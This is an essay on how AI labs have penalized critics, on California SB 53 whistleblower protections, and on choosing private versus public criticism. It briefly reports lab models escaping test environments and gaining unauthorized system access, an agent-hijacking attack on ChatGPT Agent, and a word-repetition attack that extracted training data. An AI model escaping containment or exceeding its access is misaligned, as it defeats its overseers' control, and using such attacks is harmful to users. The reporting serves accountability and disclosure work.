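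Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI later, though he didn't yet know what he would say and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could say OpenAI was behaving recklessly but couldn't freely use what he had learned there to prove it.

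Because of the ban on mentioning the agreement, outsiders could easily have mistaken the silence of OpenAI's former employees for satisfaction. If a former employee says "I can't comment", readers know to draw no conclusion from the silence, but until the Vox report, these former employees could not safely say even that.

Altman apologized the day after the report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

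Vox then obtained company documents signed by both men. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know, and repeated Vox's finding that OpenAI had used high-pressure tactics to get people to sign. The signatures show that the company's leaders had approved documents containing the threat, and it is hard to believe that nobody senior had understood it in five years. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause.

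On May 23, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement agreements. The release excluded agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. One commenter guessed that this exception covered mainly the people who had left to found Anthropic. Another worried that OpenAI might have skipped some prominent safety researchers, since anyone still under the agreement couldn't say so.

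### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, had worked or still worked at OpenAI. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the labs accountable while governments don't oversee them effectively, and that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help enough because many of the dangers come from legal conduct.

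The signers asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. It would let employees raise concerns anonymously with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It would support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets. It would also not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. The signers accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but claimed the right to go directly to the public until then.

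The signatures were evidence of fear, since all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The only person to sign by name while working at a lab was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic and, according to AIWI, stayed at Google DeepMind afterward. The letter helped make the clauses a political issue. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, cited both the letter and the clauses when they wrote to Altman.

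### Similar clauses at Anthropic

Some weeks after the Vox report, a LessWrong user wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. The user was relying on private information and knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad because Anthropic had offered people substantial money never to criticize it or mention that promise.

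Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed much of this. McCandlish wrote that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish also wrote that routine use of the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing them since June 1. According to McCandlish, anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns.

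McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee responded that theirs had clearly forbidden it. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and that it would still honor mutual ones. The former employee later said that Anthropic had released them from the whole agreement, including the parts unrelated to safety.

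The two companies' practices differed most in how much money a critic could lose. Refusing OpenAI's agreement put years of earned pay at risk, while refusing Anthropic's put severance at risk, which one commenter estimated at a few weeks' or months' salary. The same commenter had found both kinds of clause in standard severance templates from an investor and a law firm. Companies also usually pay severance to people they dismiss, so many of Anthropic's former employees would never have seen the agreement. But the two companies were about equally secretive. Anthropic evidently saw the problem by June 1, about two weeks after the Vox report, but didn't tell the public until somebody else did.

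OpenAI faced weeks of national press coverage, an open letter and questions from Congress, while much of the argument about Anthropic took place in the comments on LessWrong. Commenters there asked McCandlish pointed questions, and one suggested that he was lying when he used the word "unclear". Others defended the company's clauses as boilerplate that nobody had thought about. OpenAI's larger threat explains much of the difference in reaction, and so does timing, since Anthropic had begun removing its clauses before the post appeared. Goodwill toward Anthropic may explain some of the rest. Few people defended OpenAI's clauses as boilerplate, though that defense would have been harder to believe because tying a gag to vested equity is unusual.

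### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A lab can make criticism expensive even for people who never worked there and have no shares in it to lose. In August 2025 OpenAI began using its legal fight with Elon Musk to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticized it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven that had received subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify).

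Encode, an AI safety group, had criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business and campaigned for SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowing at large AI companies. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served one subpoena on the group and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. Calvin, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, says a sheriff's deputy arrived as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53.

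The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, had only one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that Johnston learned of his subpoena on August 19, when a roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal papers. According to The Decoder, the demands covered all of his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. Johnston later said that they also covered every former OpenAI employee the group had spoken to, and what it had said to them. That demand also threatened former employees who had talked to the group in confidence, since they might now have to worry about OpenAI reading those conversations.

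Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal part of the Musk case. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk or taken money from competitors, and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it should fit with other standards. His explanation is most plausible for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, though it denied any contact with him. The other six had no part in the lawsuit, according to Particle News, a site that summarizes press reports. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had paid them, but it didn't need their conversations with legislators to find out.

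Particle News adds that several groups, including Encode and The Midas Project, denied receiving money from Musk, and that groups reported insurance refusals and legal delays. A subpoena is a trivial expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but a group with one employee may have to stop its other work to answer one. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. The subpoenas don't seem to have silenced their best-known targets. Calvin kept quiet for about two months, but he says he wanted to avoid distracting from SB 53, and he spoke up after the governor signed it. A year later he was publishing complaints about Anthropic.

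### Coxon's resignation and the backlash

Jacob Coxon gave up shares to criticize the labs in September 2026, although no contract forced him to choose between the two. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, California time, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly, and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself while "gambling with our lives". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought that agreements among American labs had become more realistic, but that preventing a global race might take a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

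Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have begun to vest in two more. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. If he had waited until the shares began to vest, he would have been richer, but his warning would have been easier to dismiss. He still held equity in OpenAI and could be suspected of wanting Anthropic to lose ground to it, but he criticized OpenAI just as directly, and the ban he mentioned would presumably have hurt both companies.

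He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to do so. People later argued about what some of his statements meant, but he was fairly clear that he was not exposing a secret violation.

The posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had 169 million by September 13, or 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024. People were already receptive when the posts appeared. PBS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

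Several people at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of Coxon's criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Agreement from the chief executive makes it safer for employees to say the same thing. But the company gives up little by agreeing if its basic strategy stays the same, and paddo suspected as much.

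#### Who attacked the critics

The hostility came mostly from elsewhere. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X that attacked people who warn about AI. The author is apparently the same Tyler Johnston who received OpenAI's subpoena. He identified dozens of accounts promoting these attacks and sorted the posts into nine themes. Some posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or connected AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

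Every theme spiked after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, or political groups that oppose AI regulation, such as Leading The Future. He concluded that the people accusing AI safety of being a paid influence campaign were largely running one themselves.

His data support part of this. They show that people with an interest in preventing regulation posted heavily and at the same time. But a resignation seen by well over 100 million people would produce a burst of hostile posts even if nobody had planned one, and Amodei's call for a slower pace came out within days of it. Johnston also chose accounts because they were taking part in the backlash, so his figures can't show how large it was compared with the support for Coxon. He found heavy posting by commentators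 with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think fears about AI are hype. He is also an AI safety advocate, with good reason to suspect the industry of intimidation.

For someone deciding whether to speak, it may not matter much whether the attackers coordinated. Johnston describes long threads that claimed to expose former employees, and tabloid articles that looked planted to him. A critic of Anthropic can expect this treatment even from people who dislike Anthropic, because some of the attackers think the whole safety movement exists to entrench Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk is mainly to people who reach a national audience or ask for regulation, and an ordinary LessWrong post is unlikely to attract such attention.

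### Which penalties have actually happened

Few penalties are documented, and OpenAI is responsible for most of them: the threat to vested equity, the subpoenas, and Altman's attempt to remove Helen Toner from the board. Anthropic's secret agreements restrained people but didn't punish them for anything they had said. Coxon lost his shares because of when he left, and would have lost them even if he had resigned silently.

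OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, possibly for criticizing the company. Zvi Mowshowitz relays the details in *OpenAI #8* but warns that they are Aschenbrenner's own version. That account alone doesn't establish that criticism was the reason he was fired.

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case of blacklisting, in which a lab refuses to hire someone because of their public criticism or labs share a list of people to avoid. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that blacklisting never happens, because companies rarely explain rejections, and a manager who remembers a hostile post can choose another candidate without writing anything down. Many critics also never apply. Convincing evidence would probably have to come from a recruiter or a leaked message, and the people who could provide it would generally risk their jobs by doing so.

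There is better evidence that criticizing one lab doesn't prevent a career at another. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had taken second place to products there, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, was working at Anthropic when he gave a declaration in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". Anthropic had little reason to mind these statements and may have found them useful.

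Hubinger's case shows that an employee can publicly agree with a damaging criticism of Anthropic, but he was already senior there, and his chief executive soon said something similar. A graduate student who wrote the same words about a lab they hoped to join would be taking a bigger risk. A lab hiring or funding its harshest outside critics would be much stronger evidence of tolerance, but no clear example seems to be public.

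The cost therefore depends heavily on how much of the industry a person criticizes. Someone who thinks OpenAI is reckless and Anthropic is careful has several possible employers left. Someone who thinks no company should be building superintelligence would have trouble working at any of them, though they may not want to. Kokotajlo refused to keep quiet and still works in the field, running a forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, but the experience of famous critics is a poor guide to what usually happens.

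### What whistleblower law protects

Some of these consequences could be illegal in California, where several of the largest labs are based. The state's general whistleblower law already forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting violations of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly addresses the "Right to Warn" signers' objection to such laws.

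*California SB 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from retaliating against them for doing so. A frontier developer is anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The protected employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries from a model that has escaped control, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

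Such an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading control.

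The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees can rely on the older law if they think the company has violated SB 53. SB 53 makes some of the labs' promises enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. An engineer in any department who learns that the lab has skipped a test its framework requires can therefore report this with legal protection.

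| Kind of disclosure | Employees with safety duties | Other employees | Contractors and outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the attorney general or a manager about a violation of the law | Yes | Yes | No |
| Telling them about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes | No | No |
| Telling a journalist or posting on X | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | No |

The bottom row covers nearly all public criticism. Coxon's posts would not have qualified for protection because he addressed the public, worked on pretraining rather than clearly on safety, and said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. The law that Encode campaigned for wouldn't have helped Calvin and Johnston either, because they weren't employees of any lab. METR and other evaluators have no protection if a lab ends their access because of an unwelcome report. The whistleblower section also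 doesn't mention former employees, the people OpenAI's exit agreements restrained.

Employees who do qualify have advantages in court. They need only show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision to fire or punish them. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

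The fine for retaliation under SB 53 is only $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, while breaking the law's other rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million. Because $10,000 is negligible to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, deterrence probably has to come mainly from the threat of a lawsuit. The Institute also worries that the threshold of 50 casualties will discourage reports from people who can't calculate how bad an accident would be. Luskin (2025) argues that the law falls short on whistleblowing, but welcomes its secure channel for reports and its requirement that companies tell employees their rights.

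That channel is an anonymous internal process, which every large frontier developer must now provide. The developer must send whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. Anthropic already had a version of this process in 2024, when an employee described it on LessWrong. Reports went to McCandlish by default, and employees who didn't trust him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei was in charge of the reports. One reader pointed out that this was a problem for anyone with a complaint about the chief executive, who is her brother. No rule can guarantee anonymity either, because if only three people knew about a canceled test, their managers could probably guess who reported it.

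The public may never hear of a report to the attorney general, which is a drawback for a critic who wants public accountability. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized annual summary of them, which should give the first indication of how many lab employees have used the law.

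## Choosing between private feedback and public criticism

Most people who find fault with a lab have no violation to report to the attorney general. They can give the lab private feedback, criticize it publicly, or do one and then the other. People who favor one channel tend to compare its best results with the other's worst.

### What each channel can do

An email to the person who runs a lab's safety tests can list ten technical problems, including some the sender isn't sure about. The recipient can ask questions, admit a mistake and fix it without embarrassing anyone. The sender can also mention details that are too confidential to publish. But a busy recipient can ignore the email without consequence, and even a sympathetic one may lack the authority to act.

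Public criticism usually has to be shorter and more certain than private feedback, and managers who feel attacked may defend a policy they would otherwise have dropped. But it leaves a record that others can use, such as a legislator drafting a bill or a graduate considering a job offer. It also gives the lab a reason to respond, because readers may take silence to mean the lab has no good answer.

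Zach Stein-Perlman tried both private and public feedback while building AI Lab Watch. He emailed several labs questions about their safety practices, such as whether they let outsiders test models for dangerous abilities before release. A week later he had one limited reply, from someone writing in a personal capacity, and no answers. He then posted the questions on LessWrong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, sent corrections and two facts that hadn't been public, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. No other lab had sent substantive corrections by the time he reported this. This is only mild evidence for going public, because he admitted that he hadn't tried hard to get answers privately, and a week is not long for questions that a company's lawyers might want to see.

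Dario Amodei thinks publicity has sometimes backfired, and cites SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. He gave this account on December 6, 2026, in a reply to a critic, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei wrote that social media posts made the bill look very likely to pass, but that every large AI company hated it and a veto was almost certain unless at least one became neutral. He spent weeks on the problem, many hours a day, sketching several alternative structures for the bill and writing most of a letter proposing amendments. In his view, safety advocates pushed too strong a bill and made the issue partisan, which unintentionally helped the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026.

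He may well be right about the bill's chances. But Anthropic's quieter effort failed too, since the other companies still found the amended bill too strict and the governor vetoed it. Amodei also recalls an investor who made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. People that hostile to regulation would probably have organized against it no matter what advocates posted.

### Why private success is hard to verify

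Amodei wrote in the same reply that Anthropic did most of its policy work in private. He says the company drafted a stronger version of what became SB 53 and played a key part in passing an Illinois law that he considers the country's strongest on AI. These claims may be true, but they come from the head of the company, and outsiders can't easily check them because much of the evidence is in meetings and phone calls. It is also hard to check critics' claims that they talked a lab out of something, since the lab rarely has a reason to confirm them and the critic may have promised to keep the conversation confidential.

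This secrecy can make private feedback look less or more effective than it is. Suppose critics send the labs 100 private complaints in a year, and the labs act on 20. Five of the successful critics mention it publicly, but only one of the 80 unsuccessful critics does, because the others still hope the labs will listen next time. Counting the publicly known successes would miss 15 of the 20. Calculating a success rate from the six public accounts would give 83%, when the real rate is 20%.

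Public criticism is easier to count, but people misread its results too. A lab that announces a change the week after an angry post may be reacting to the post, or it may have been working on the change for months. Critics tend to credit themselves, and companies tend to say they had already planned the change. A change that came before a criticism can't have resulted from it. But if a lab defends a policy on Friday and by Sunday is answering its critics' objections one at a time, the critics probably contributed to that shift.

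Critics could also make their private influence easier to check. Someone who writes to a lab can keep a dated copy and say at the outset that they will publish it once the lab has made the change. To prove the date without revealing the contents, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the letter. Anyone who later sees the letter can repeat the calculation and confirm that the letter existed when the hash was published. This would show what the critic asked for and when, though it wouldn't prove that the request caused the change.

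### Telling the lab first, with a deadline

Computer security researchers have long faced a similar choice. If they told a software company privately about a flaw, it might leave its customers exposed for years. If they published immediately, criminals could exploit the flaw before anyone had fixed it. Many of them settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, which usually goes like this:

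1. The researcher documents the flaw well enough for someone else to reproduce it.
2. The researcher sends the details privately to the company and says when they will publish.
3. The company confirms the flaw and works on a fix, and may ask for a short extension if the fix is nearly ready.
4. The researcher publishes after the company has released the fix, or when the deadline passes without one.

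Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If a company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users can install the update. In July 2025 it began to announce, about a week after each report, which company received it and when the deadline expires. Outsiders can therefore see how long a company has had a report, without learning anything that would help an attacker.

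With a deadline, the company knows the flaw will become public whether or not it is fixed, so it has a reason to fix it first. The researcher also does not have to judge, after months of friendly emails, whether the company is really trying.

Researchers have used this procedure on an AI product. In 2023 a group that included Google DeepMind employees found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30, and published on November 28, 90 days after telling the company.

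*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose AI have few good ways to report them and little legal protection when they do. To make this kind of reporting routine, it proposes a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for the researchers who file them. AI companies would run disclosure programs that cover more than ordinary security bugs, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would send each report to everyone it might affect, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

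AI flaws don't fit the procedure perfectly. A software company can often fix a flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but a lab may have to retrain a model or filter its output, and the underlying weakness may still remain. If there is no good fix after 90 days, publishing the method could help people who want to misuse the model. The researcher can instead publish what the flaw allows and how serious it is, without publishing the method.

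Complaints about a lab's conduct usually require less advance notice than security flaws. Security researchers accept a long delay because early publication would help attackers, but news that a lab skipped a promised safety test would help hardly anyone do harm. Advance notice is still useful, since the lab can correct factual errors in the complaint or fix the problem, but a week or two should usually be enough. A longer delay mostly gives the lab time to prepare its defense. The critic also has to be willing to publish when the time is up. Someone who depends on the lab for access may hesitate to set a deadline at all, because a manager could take even a polite one as a threat.

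### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic began promoting its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for regulating frontier AI, to state and federal lawmakers. Some congressional offices wanted to see the proposals as a bill, so the company wrote a draft and shared it confidentially with a few of them. Politico obtained the draft and published it on October 16, citing three anonymous people who knew about the effort, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the proposals were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

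The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, check the labs' models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

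#### What safety advocates objected to

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's version was much weaker, partly because evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

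The draft's rules for blocking a model caused the most anger. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing one. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that dangerous models would probably become harder to block than under existing law.

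Advocates also thought the draft was too rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so once the bill had overridden state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. This rigidity is a serious weakness in a law about a technology that changes every few months. Hashim acknowledged that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on labs' security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

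#### How Anthropic responded

| Date in 2026 | Response | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 16 | Calvin writes that the draft made him "viscerally angry" | About 3 hours |
| October 18 | Anthropic's head of federal affairs promises to revise the wording on state laws | 2 days |
| October 20 | Amodei replies to Calvin and agrees that Anthropic could have handled the draft better | 4 days |
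| December 6 | Amodei says the draft overrode too much state law, but is unsure whether Anthropic will write a new one | 51 days |

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, made the promise of October 18 in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the new wording would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. On the other objections, Cimino promised only to keep talking. The company had taken its thresholds from California law, and Cimino thought it was probably time to reconsider them. Cimino defended the courts' role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but accepted that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does.

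Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterward. Calvin wasn't satisfied either. He put the draft last in a list of nine complaints, which also included Anthropic's spending on automating AI research and its decision to drop a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. He was asking what sort of company Anthropic had become, which better wording on state laws wouldn't settle. Amodei's long reply to the list addressed that larger question by citing decisions that had cost the company money, including its strong safeguards against biological misuse.

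In December, according to 凤凰网, Amodei also admitted that Anthropic shouldn't have packaged the text to look like a complete bill. He said he hadn't read it because it was a quick, practical effort and the company wasn't seriously trying to get it passed. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with legislators in Washington. He promised that Anthropic would support federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum, leaving states free to set stricter ones.

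The critics therefore won a specific promise in two days, but after seven weeks it was still unclear whether there would be a new draft to include it. The promise was almost certainly a result of the criticism, because on October 16 the company was defending the draft without reservation, and two days later Cimino was going through the critics' main objections one by one. The December position has other possible causes. Anthropic was already turning Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development into policy, incidents of AI systems misbehaving over the summer had changed the politics, and Amodei had published a second essay with tougher proposals the week before.

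Most of the critics couldn't have raised these objections privately, because they didn't know the draft existed until Politico published it. The congressional offices that received it could have, and perhaps did. If so, the spokesperson's confident defense on October 16 suggests they hadn't changed many minds.

The leak also let outsiders compare what Anthropic asked for in private with what it supported in public. Amodei insists that the two have always been the same. He argues that a rule that looks lenient can be strict in practice, because an agency that can block any model at will often becomes careless, while one that has to justify itself in court must be rigorous. That is a reasonable argument for involving a court, but it doesn't explain why the draft told the court to consider only one side's harms.

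### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that this seemed to break Google's promises to the US government and at international summits. Google published its first report about a week later. According to a PauseAI timeline, Google added a mention of outside testers on April 28, but didn't name them or say whether any government had been involved.

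PauseAI's British branch asked its members to email their MPs about this, and on August 29 it published an open letter from lawmakers to Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. TIME counted 60 signers, including former defense secretary Des Browne, while PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The lawmakers accused Google of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had accepted in 2024. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), they wanted the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a specific timetable for safety reports on all future models.

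Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It released its next major model, Gemini 3, on November 18 (81 days after the letter). This time it published the safety documentation on the same day, and it named the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among the outsiders who had examined the model.

The letter can't have caused the first report, which Google had published four months earlier. The press coverage in April may have led Google to publish it sooner, but Google had described the model as experimental and had said that documentation would follow. The improvements with Gemini 3 are closer to what the lawmakers requested, but European Union rules on documenting general-purpose AI had taken effect in August and California had adopted SB 53 in September, so Google also had legal reasons to be more open. Google doesn't seem to have published the timetable, which would have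 been the clearest sign that the letter had worked.

The campaign still had some value as a record. Sixty lawmakers had publicly objected to a lab treating a voluntary promise as optional, and they or their colleagues could cite that objection when arguing for a binding rule. PauseAI couldn't have created that record with a private letter to Hassabis, even if the letter had succeeded.

### Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent

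In one case the company and its critic both credited private feedback with fixing security flaws. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, found two new security flaws in it. An attacker who combined these with a way of hijacking AI agents could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Both organizations described this publicly in September.

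Publishing could hardly have gotten CAISI a faster response, and it would have put users at risk until the flaws were fixed. The claim that CAISI's report led to the fix is also unusually credible, because the two accounts agree and the fix matched the report. But OpenAI had other reasons to act quickly. The flaws endangered its customers, they were evidently easy to fix, and the complaint came from the government. OpenAI would presumably have fixed them for almost anyone who could demonstrate the attack. A researcher who privately asked the company to delay a profitable model for three months probably wouldn't get an answer within one business day.

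### Which channel to choose

Urgency can favor either private feedback or public criticism. If the lab can remove the danger itself and wants to, a private message to the right engineer is the fastest way to get it fixed, and silence protects users until the fix is ready. If the danger comes from a decision that managers want to make, such as releasing a model next week or getting a bill through Congress, a long private exchange may use up the time left to stop it. A critic can still warn the lab before going public, but may have to give one day's notice rather than 90.

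Private feedback also needs a contact who responds and can either make the change or reach someone who can. A researcher who agrees with every criticism but has no say over the policy is not much use. The critic can find out whether a contact can help by asking what will change and when. If the contact can't say, even after checking with colleagues, the critic has little to lose by publishing.

Keeping criticism private does very little to protect a lab once its fault is public. After the first press report on OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, critics could not have spared the company embarrassment by writing to it privately. Private feedback can still help at that stage, such as by offering replacement wording for a bad clause, which a lab's lawyers might accept more readily from an email than from an angry post.

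Sometimes people outside the lab need the information whatever the lab does. Members of Congress considering Anthropic's draft needed to know that it might make dangerous models harder to block, and would have needed to know even if the company had privately agreed. The same is true of job applicants, customers, and other labs with the same flaw. If only the lab needs to know, the critic can start privately and ask for a date for fixing the problem. Any date the lab agrees to can also be the deadline for publishing.

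## Choosing which lab to criticize

Public critics have to choose which labs to target, because hardly anyone can follow every lab closely and each company can easily ignore a complaint about many at once. Some critics concentrate on the labs most likely to respond, and others on the labs that behave worst, which are often different companies.

### The responsive lab or the reckless one

The argument for criticizing responsive labs is that criticism can change what they do. A lab that publishes a safety framework and recruits people who worry about extinction has something to lose when someone shows that it broke a promise. Two days after the leak, Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill, while a company that never replies to safety researchers would probably have done nothing. Rivals may also copy a change at a leading lab, or legislators may require it of everyone, much as California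 made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers after several labs had adopted them voluntarily.

If critics always choose the lab that listens, a lab can avoid criticism by ignoring it. Employees who argue that their company should publish more about its safety tests will have a harder time persuading colleagues who can point to a secretive rival that nobody criticizes.

Critics who focus on the least safe developers think those companies have the most to fix. This approach is also fairer. If a lab with mediocre testing gets ten hostile posts and a lab with almost no testing gets none, job applicants and legislators may well conclude that the first lab is more dangerous, since they can't tell that critics chose it because it responds to criticism. The drawback is that a company that doesn't care about safety may not care about criticism either.

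"Least safe" is also ambiguous, because the company with the worst practices may pose less danger than a more careful company with much stronger models. Mistral came last in the newest AI Safety Index, while the top three companies build the most capable models. Someone who wants to reduce the total danger could reasonably criticize those three rather than Mistral.

### What research on boycotts suggests

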